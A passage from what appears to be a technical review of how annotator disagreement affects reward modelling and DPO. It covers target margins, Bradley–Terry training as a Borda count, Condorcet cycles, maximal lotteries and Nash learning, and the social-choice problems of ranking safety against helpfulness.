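These models detect some disagreement, but a model with an AUROC of 0.615 still ranks a split pair below an agreed one 38% of the time. A developer who used the scores to remove split pairs would remove many agreed ones too. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a model costs less than collecting several labels for every pair, and it could help decide which pairs need more labels.

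PLC-DPO's weight for ties is another possible signal. Cho and colleagues trained a model on UltraFeedback and computed this weight for all 10,461 MultiPref pairs. It averaged 0.081 on the 4,413 unanimous pairs, 0.090 on the 4,774 divided ones and 0.100 on the 1,274 where a tie was the most common answer. The averages are in the right order, and with so many pairs the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they are small, so the method would treat a divided pair almost exactly like a unanimous one.

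PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grew when Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback training pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. Its win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. The ties came from a single set of scores, so the result doesn't show how PLC-DPO handles strong disagreement between people.

### What a target margin does to a split vote

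Suppose a share $p$ of annotators favours A over B, and every vote enters training as its own preference pair. Let $m$ be A's reward minus B's. The reward margin is $m$ for a vote for A and $-m$ for a vote for B. With a target margin $g$, the average loss is

$$L(m) = p\log\left(1+e^{g-m}\right) + (1-p)\log\left(1+e^{g+m}\right)$$

The loss is lowest where the two groups of votes push equally hard:

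$$p\,\sigma(g-m) = (1-p)\,\sigma(g+m)$$

Writing $k = p/(1-p)$ for the odds turns this into a quadratic equation in $e^m$. Its positive solution gives

$$m^* = \log\frac{(k-1)e^{g} + \sqrt{(k-1)^2e^{2g} + 4k}}{2}$$

Without a target margin, this is $\log k$. If 70% of annotators favour A, the best margin is 0.85, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts back to 70%. With $g = 1$, the best margin is 1.43, which the formula converts to 81%. The table gives the best margins for other votes, with the agreement each implies in brackets.

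| Votes for A | No target margin | $g = 1$ | $g = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 60% | 0.41 (60%) | 0.73 (68%) | 1.40 (80%) |
| 70% | 0.85 (70%) | 1.43 (81%) | 2.31 (91%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 4.08 (98%) |

As the margin grows in the majority's favour, the majority's push normally weakens and the minority's gets stronger. A target margin delays this, so the two balance at a larger margin. An even split still gives a margin of zero, but the margins of small majorities grow the most in proportion. Compared with no target margin, $g = 1$ makes the margin 1.8 times as large for a 60% majority and 1.4 times as large for a 90% one.

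Target margins based on the strength of each preference can have the opposite effect. Suppose three annotators slightly prefer the short necklace answer, with no target margin, and the fourth significantly prefers the long one, with a target margin of 2. The best margin in favour of the short answer falls from 1.10 to 0.78, because the target margin gives the dissenting vote more influence.

RMO widens the margin on a split vote much less. With the settings Ru and colleagues used for DPO, the auxiliary loss adds a push of about 0.004 per unit of log-probability towards the response each vote favours. If 70% of the votes favour A, the net push towards A is 0.0016. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO balances this when the model predicts a 71.6% preference for A.

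If only the majority label is kept, the minority's votes have no effect on training. As with a unanimous vote, no finite reward gap minimizes the loss, with or without a target margin.

### Why trained models differ from the formula

The formula assumes that the model can set each pair's margin independently and that training continues until the loss stops falling. It also assumes that $p$ reflects what people in general prefer, but an estimate from a few votes may not. If 70% of people prefer A, there is about a 25% chance that four random annotators all choose the same response. The best margin for that pair is then infinite, even if every vote is kept.

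Models use the same parameters for every pair, so training on one pair also affects similar pairs. Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter answer to each of many similar questions, and four people vote on each question. If the developer leaves out questions with two-to-two votes, the shorter answer wins on 89% of the remaining questions. A model that can't tell the questions apart will then settle at a margin of 2.05 instead of widening it forever. With $g = 1$, it will settle at 2.94, which corresponds to 95% agreement. This also applies to datasets such as Anthropic HH, where each pair has only one label and disagreement shows up only across similar pairs.

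Stopping training early can hide the effect. At a margin of zero, a 70% majority produces a net push of 0.20 without a target margin and 0.29 with $g = 1$. After a short training run, both models may still be below the margin that matches the votes. The target margin widens the model's margin faster, but the model becomes overconfident only if training continues long enough.

Some results fit this account. Zhang and colleagues' reward model was more confident about split pairs after training on majority labels than after training on all votes. In Pan and colleagues' tests, SimPO's predictions on split pairs were much further from 50–50 than DPO's. SimPO uses a target margin but also calculates rewards differently from DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.

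Win rates from judge models would probably not reveal this overconfidence. When Zhang and colleagues gave a judge model pairs from MultiPref, it chose a winner for 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators were split and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When annotators were divided between an answer and a refusal, the judge preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Its average score was 8.48 out of 10 for responses that covered several readings of an unclear request, and 6.94 for responses that asked what the user meant.

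They found the same bias in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts their model rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between answering and refusing, and WildBench's judge preferred the answer every time. A model would lose all of these comparisons if it refused whenever some people thought it should. Training that follows the majority more closely could therefore raise the win rate while serving the minority worse.

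### When a wider margin is a correction

If the minority's votes are slips, the vote understates how many people prefer A, and a wider margin may be closer to the truth. Suppose a share $p$ of people really prefer A, and each annotator records the wrong response with probability $e$. The recorded share is then $q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

With a recorded share of 70% and a slip rate of 10%, the true share is 75%. A target margin of 1 implies 81%, which would be right only if the slip rate were 17%. The slip rate needed to justify the same margin would be 21% for a recorded share of 60% and 6% for one of 90%.

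Using a fixed target margin therefore means assuming more slips when the vote is closer. That assumption could be right if close pairs are harder to judge, but it could also come from mistaking differences in taste for slips. If the slip rate is known, the formula above corrects for it directly.

### Consistent differences in judgments of harm

One way to separate slips from real differences is to check whether the same people depart from the average in a predictable way. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked 100 people in the United States to each rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. The ratings varied most for prompts of middling to high harm.

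They then showed GPT-4.1 example ratings for 100 of the prompts and had it predict one person's ratings for the other 50. Its average error was 25.4 points when the examples were the group's average ratings and 19.6 points when they were that person's own. If people departed from the average only because of random slips, their own ratings wouldn't have led to better predictions than the group's averages did.

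Part of this improvement may come from how people use the scale. Someone who rates every prompt 20 points above the average is easier to predict from their own ratings, but may still rank the prompts in the same order as everyone else and so agree with them in pairwise comparisons. Comparing how well the model predicts each person's ranking would show how much of the improvement comes from differences that affect preferences.

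Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. The remaining differences are not necessarily noise, because a person's own ratings were much more useful for prediction than the small effects of these traits might suggest.

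### Where offensive speech becomes hate speech

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for real disagreement in the reasons people give for their labels. They analysed HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that led them to their choice.

The crowdworkers disagreed on about half of the posts. In 42.6% of the 950 disputed test posts, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues see this as a sign that people draw the line between the two in different places. But only three pairs of labels are possible, so even an equal division would put up to a third of the disputes at this boundary. The paper's significance test checks whether some labels attract more disagreement than others, which is a different question.

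The highlighted words are better evidence. For each pair of annotators who disagreed at this boundary, Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. The overlap was above 0.5 for 58% of these pairs. It averaged 0.59 for annotators who chose different labels and 0.57 for those who chose the same one, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but still disagreed.

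These annotators had evidently noticed the same parts of the post, so careless reading probably doesn't explain most of the disputes. But an annotator could still have clicked the wrong option, or been unsure where to draw the line and might have chosen differently the next day. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post, they can't separate different standards from noise.

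They also trained three versions of BERT, an older and smaller language model, and compared their predictions with the majority labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence in wrong answers at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.801 | 0.579 | 0.710 |
| Share of votes for each label | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.648 |
| A separate output for each annotator | 0.826 | 0.545 | 0.495 |

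Some of the drop in accuracy on disputed posts is unavoidable, because another panel might reach a different verdict. If two thirds of people would call a post hate speech and the rest would call it offensive, a new panel of three would choose hate speech by majority only 74% of the time. Muhumuza and colleagues treat the drop as a failure that none of the methods could fix.

The confidence figures bear more directly on margins. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels barely changed accuracy but made the model less confident when it was wrong. The calculation for split votes predicts this, since a majority label removes the minority's influence on training and vote shares restore it.

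### Counting the slips

Asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again would measure how many labels are slips. The second round should take place several weeks later, so that people don't remember their choices, and should show the responses in the opposite order, so that they don't repeat a choice by clicking on the same side. If each label is independently wrong with probability $e$, a person's two answers to the same pair will differ with probability $2e(1-e)$.

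| Slip rate | Answers that change on a second look | Pairs that slips alone would split among four annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 12% | 21% | 40% |

If MultiPref's annotators judged the same pairs again and changed about a fifth of their answers, slips could account for nearly all the split votes, but if they changed only 4%, most of the splits would need another explanation. A sample of 2,000 repeated judgments would be enough for this test, since at a change rate of 10% the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points.

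An annotator with only a slight preference may change their answer without having made a mistake either time, so the test should record the strength of each preference. The test would also miss some mistakes. For example, an annotator who doesn't know what the Sieve of Eratosthenes does will probably make the same error twice. Researchers could find these mistakes by pointing out the error and asking whether the annotator wants to change the label.

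## Whether many annotators can be given one consistent target

Even if annotators still disagree after researchers correct every mistake, training can give the model one target, because any voting rule turns divided votes into a result. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into one decision, offers many such rules. Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to pooled votes already use one, usually without deliberately choosing it.

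### The voting rule inside Bradley–Terry training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fit to many people's votes puts the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. In a Borda count, a response gets one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response, and the response with the most points comes first.

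The slope of the loss shows why. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $a$ to response $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$, and let $u(a)$ be the reward of $a$. Where the average loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(u(a) - u(b)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the Borda count of $a$, up to a constant and a change of scale. The right-hand side, the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, is the same increasing function of $u(a)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

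This order can differ from what most annotators want. Suppose five annotators rank three answers to the necklace question. A is the short answer, B is the long one, and C is a copy of B with a factual mistake added. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two want more detail and rank them B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Majorities won against the other two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
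| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Fitted reward | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

A beats both other answers by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the answer that wins a majority against every other. But B gets two votes against A and all five against C, for a total of seven to A's six. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the reference model was equally likely to write either answer, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would make B about 21 times as likely as A.

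If the annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same votes, with colours in place of answers, to show that adding an option nobody ranks first can change the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the weaknesses that training inherits from the Borda count. Another is a tendency to favour widely acceptable second choices over what a majority strongly wants.

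Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three annotators who prefer A claim that the flawed copy is better than the correct long answer, B falls to 5 points and A wins with 6.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for each response. Real pairs usually come from a model that writes some answers more often than others. If the model samples both responses independently, then by the same derivation the reward ranks each response by its average win rate against the model's own output. In the example, B then comes first only if the flawed copy makes up more than a fifth of the samples. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, add that training can't implement the Borda count if the reward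 must be a linear function of a response's features.

### When each pair has one label

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It assumes that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, which is close to common practice. Every $p(a,b)$ is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda count is the number of pairs it won. If one response won all its pairs, it is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda count, so training ranks it first.

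But each majority in this theorem consists of one person. Suppose one of the five people, chosen at random for each pair, labels each of the three necklace pairs. A wins both its pairs and comes first 36% of the time, and B does so 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three have the same reward. Training follows the labels in every case, as the theorem requires, but B is the most likely to come first even though three of the five people rank it below A.

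The result also requires the model to treat each pair separately. If the model can't distinguish similar questions, the single labels on those questions act as pooled votes, and the fitted model again ranks by Borda count.

Xiao and colleagues themselves call the result "largely incidental", because it depends on developers paying for only one label per pair. For pairs with several labels, they propose training on the majority's choice. This ranks responses by the number of pairs they win, a voting method called the Copeland rule, and A wins the necklace example by two pairs to one. Majority labels make a model overconfident on pairs that divide annotators, but here they rank the response that most people want at the top.

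Another approach replaces the loss with constraints. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a linear program whose solutions, if any exist, respect unanimous preferences and rank the Condorcet winner first.

### Majorities that form a circle

Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. Three annotators can each have a clear ranking and still produce majorities that contradict one another.

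| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Each response gets three Borda points, so the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts an even split on every pair.

No other rewards would match the votes. A two-to-one majority corresponds to a margin of log 2, or about 0.69, so the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A would have to add up to about 2.08. But these margins always add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once.

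Equal rewards leave the odds between the three answers unchanged from the reference model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect that in practice, chance variation in training would give one answer a slightly higher reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward 0.1 higher would multiply that answer's odds against each of the others by 2.7.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair of responses is tied, a reward that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, all the majorities fit a single ranking, and any rewards that decrease down the ranking agree with them. This requirement is weak because the reward only has to be higher for the response the majority prefers, regardless of the majority's size.

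Even when some reward function agrees with every majority preference, training may not find it. In the five-annotator example, the majority preferences contain no cycle, and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C agree with all of them, but a Bradley–Terry model fit to the pooled votes ranks B first.

### More responses or more annotators

Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely cycles are. If at least three annotators each choose a ranking of $n$ responses completely at random, then

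$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, summarise this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but $n$ counts responses, and three annotators are enough.

This calculation shows where the exponential comes from. Three annotators who rank three responses at random produce a cycle one time in 18. Thirty responses contain ten independent groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is about 44% or higher. With 300 responses, it is about 99.7% or higher.

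People don't rank responses at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$. Annotators rank from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the bound has the same form, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

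Under the Luce model, the result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. An annotator ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of $\log \lambda_i$, so one reward describes the whole population exactly. The cycles arise because a few annotators rank many responses, some of which are almost equally good. If the set of responses is fixed and their weights $\lambda_i$ differ, the cycles disappear as more annotators are asked.

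*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes the same pattern in a model where voters and candidates have positions drawn from a normal distribution. Small samples of voters produce cycles more often than large ones, and an infinitely large population produces none.

A cycle can persist in a large population only if groups of people rank the responses differently, as in the three-annotator example. Liu and colleagues estimate how unusual such cycles are by considering every way to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these divisions give a cycle. Real populations may not be spread evenly over the divisions, so this figure doesn't predict how often cycles occur in practice.

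A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes. No reward can agree with all six majorities, but one can still rank the fourth response first.

### What a better representation can and can't fix

A reward model sees a response only through a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the text. Two responses with the same representation get the same reward. Dong and colleagues ask how this affects the cost of disagreement. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest possible loss, that of a predictor that knows the exact share of annotators who prefer each response, and divide the excess in two:

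$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

The true share of annotators who prefer one response to the other is $\bar p$, the average of that share over all responses the model represents identically is $\tilde p$, and the share the rewards predict is $\hat p$. The embedding loss arises when the model doesn't distinguish between different responses, and the agreement cost comes from fitting a single reward to the remaining preferences.

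The worked example is the three-way cycle among A, B and C. If the representation can't distinguish A from C, the two must have equal rewards. B loses to A by two to one and beats C by two to one, which averages to an even split, so the model has no agreement cost but a large embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three, the embedding loss is zero, but the preferences no longer average out and no reward can fit the cycle.

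Dong and colleagues call this a trade-off, because a richer representation lowers the embedding loss but exposes more conflicts. They also extend it to DPO. In tests on simulated data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation grew. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size.

The two parts do move in opposite directions, but the claim about their total needs qualifying. In the worked example the total doesn't change, because both models predict an even split for every pair and have an excess loss of 0.057 on each. A model that gains new features and keeps its old ones can still make the same predictions as before, so the lowest loss it can reach on the same data can't rise. If the measured total rises, something else must be the cause, such as how the researchers fitted the rewards or the limits they placed on them.

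The decomposition still distinguishes between what a better model could learn and what no single reward can express. However, a high agreement cost doesn't prove that cycles are common. In the five-annotator example, the cost is positive because the model predicts a share of 58% where the true share is 40%, but the majority preferences contain no cycle.

### Looking for cycles in real data

Detecting a Condorcet cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt, with several people comparing every pair. Most preference training doesn't need such data, and the available figures on these cycles come from other kinds of voting.

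*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of the elections it examined, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. The elections without one include ties as well as cycles. Where a Condorcet winner existed, the Borda count chose it 88% of the time, so elections where Borda chose the wrong candidate were nearly as common as elections with no Condorcet winner. Language-model responses differ from election candidates, though, because a model can produce any number of near-copies.

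Majority voting between objectives can produce cycles, just as majority voting between people can. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models by majority vote across metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test. The search covered 20 combinations of three metrics and every group of three models with complete data, so finding at least one cycle in a subject is little evidence of how common cycles are.

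A single judge can be inconsistent too. According to *ELSPR* (2025), judge models sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and smaller judges trained on their output do the same. Such cycles can't come from disagreement between people, so a developer who finds them in a judge model's labels should check the judge before drawing conclusions about human preferences.

### Returning a distribution over answers

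In the three-way cycle, whichever answer a developer chooses, two of the three annotators would rather have a particular other one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore propose that the target should be a distribution over answers, called a maximal lottery. Let $M_{ab}$ be the number of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A lottery $\pi$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $\pi'$,

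$$\sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\, M_{ab}\, \pi'(b) \ge 0$$

In other words, when one answer comes from $\pi$ and another from $\pi'$, the expected vote is never against the answer from $\pi$.

For the cycle, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third. If it gave A one half and B and C a quarter each, always answering C would beat it. C would face A half the time and win by one vote, and face B a quarter of the time and lose by one vote, for an average lead of a quarter of a vote.

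If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always chooses it. In the five-annotator example, it returns A every time, with or without the flawed copy, so the two people who prefer B never get their choice. For two responses, Xiao and colleagues suggest instead producing each as often as people prefer it, which here means A 60% of the time and B 40%.

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, offers a way to train a model towards the maximal lottery. It has no reward model. A preference model reads two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle. Training then becomes a game between two policies, in which each tries to write responses that people prefer to the other's:

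$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing only its own responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. They also report that the approach followed majority preferences and handled preference cycles better than standard RLHF in controlled experiments.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the trained policy always gives the same response if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. In their Luce model with three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of responses $n$ grows, so they expect Nash learning to keep its output varied. They describe this as preserving minority preferences, but the variety may again come from having few annotators. And when a Condorcet winner exists, the policy still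 never gives the responses that a minority prefers to it.

These results also assume that the penalty for moving away from the reference model shrinks to zero. Real training keeps some penalty, so the trained model's output lies between the lottery and the reference model's output.

The even cycle is a poor test of whether Nash learning is better than an ordinary reward, because Xiao and colleagues show that fitted rewards also give each answer one third when converted directly into probabilities. The five-annotator example distinguishes the methods more clearly, since Bradley–Terry training favours B and the lottery returns A.

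### Writing an answer that the group accepts

A model can write a new answer instead of choosing between the existing ones. Suppose each annotator in the cycle ranks a fourth answer, D, second. D then beats each of A, B and C by two votes to one. Nobody ranks D first, but it is the Condorcet winner and also has the most Borda points.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that people with differing views could agree on. Participants wrote their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and rated statements the model generated for their group. A reward model learned to predict each person's rating from that person's written opinion. The system then generated several statements and ranked them by predicted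 appeal to the whole group.

More than 65% of the time, participants preferred the resulting statements to the best opinions written by people. When the researchers left out some members' opinions without telling the group, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement. This suggests that the model was using what people had written and not just producing bland text.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this into an AI mediator that revises its draft statement after people criticise it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, they report that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

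The consensus in this research is among people, who read the statement and can reject it. Ranking the drafts still requires a rule, such as average approval or the approval of the least satisfied member. A shared statement also cannot settle whether a model should answer a dangerous request when the group is split.

### A coherent rule that people can still reject

A rule can give a clear result that people still have good reasons to object to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about whose preferences are counted. If developers pool labels from contractors who don't represent society, the trained model follows a rule applied to the contractors' preferences, which may differ from society's. Collecting more labels from the same contractors doesn't add the preferences of the people left out.

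Labels also differ from votes in an election. Voters know they are making a collective decision and can find out how officials will count their ballots, whereas annotators usually follow a company's instructions about what makes a response better. Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that such differences affect how far results about voting apply to training.

Even a representative vote may not reflect how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose mentioning it makes 80% of users worse off by one unit and the other 20% better off by ten. Users would gain 1.2 units on average, but they would vote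 against it four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much a person gains.

Other objections concern decisions that a group shouldn't make for an individual. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen showed that no rule can work for any set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and guarantee two people the final say over their own affairs all at once.

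In an invented example of this conflict, a model can give blunt medical statistics to Ann, to Ben or to neither. Ann most wants neither of them to get the statistics, but would rather read them herself than have Ben read them. Ben most wants Ann to read them, but would rather read them himself than have neither do so. If each person controls their own answers, Ann's preference ranks "neither" above "Ann", and Ben's ranks "Ben" above "neither". But both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", so the rankings form a cycle. A developer who wants one rule for everybody must either overrule a unanimous preference or take away one person's control over their own answers.

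The problem of legitimacy would remain even if cycles were rare. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) quotes the political scientist Sean Ingham, who argues that results of this kind threaten one majoritarian account of democratic legitimacy even if cycles never occur. The five-annotator example has no cycle, but the majority still loses under the Borda count, and its members could reasonably ask who chose that rule.

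A fair procedure can give people a reason to accept a result they disagree with. Even if the reward doesn't fit every vote, developers could publish the voting rule, explain how they chose the annotators, and let people challenge the outcome.

### What a ranking of objectives settles

Ranking objectives by priority, as SPA does with safety and helpfulness, always gives a consistent order of responses once each response has a score on every objective. It also prevents an accidental vote between the objectives, which happens when developers pool helpfulness and harmlessness labels without recording which is which. Bradley–Terry training then treats the labels as votes from two kinds of annotator.

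Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic HH. They trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together, then gave them pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They also developed a method that estimates a distribution of rewards for each response. The cautious version of this method scores the response by the low end of that distribution.

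| Labels and scoring | Harmful response scored higher (%) | Helpfulness labels predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both, ordinary reward | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, low end of the distribution | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Pooling the labels produced a compromise that nobody had chosen, and a harmful response scored higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. The cautious version cut that share almost in half without information about which objective each label referred to. A developer who has that information can keep the labels separate and rank responses by harmlessness first. These results come from reward model scores, so they don't show how often a trained chatbot would give the harmful answers.

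Annotators may disagree about the ranking itself. Their majority preferences still can't form a cycle if there are only two objectives, everyone accepts the scores, an odd number of annotators each use a weighted sum, and nobody is indifferent between two responses. As the weight on safety rises from zero to one, a person's preference between two given responses changes at most once. The annotator with the median weight on safety is therefore on the majority's side for every pair, and that person's ranking is a consistent target. Putting safety strictly first is one possible choice of weight, and it may be far from the median.

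Adding a third objective can make majority preferences inconsistent. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C on harmlessness, B, C, A on honesty, and C, A, B on helpfulness. If three annotators agree on these rankings but each puts a different objective first, their preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A developer can end the cycle by imposing one order of objectives, but two of the three annotators would have chosen a different order.

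Ranking safety above helpfulness also doesn't help when people disagree about what is harmful, as the annotators in Safe RLHF and PLURIHARMS did. Three annotators could all put safety first and still produce a majority cycle, if they ranked three answers from safest to least safe as ABC, BCA and CAB. None of them sees a tie on safety, so helpfulness never affects their choices. Applying a safety-first rule therefore requires someone to decide whose judgment of harm to use.
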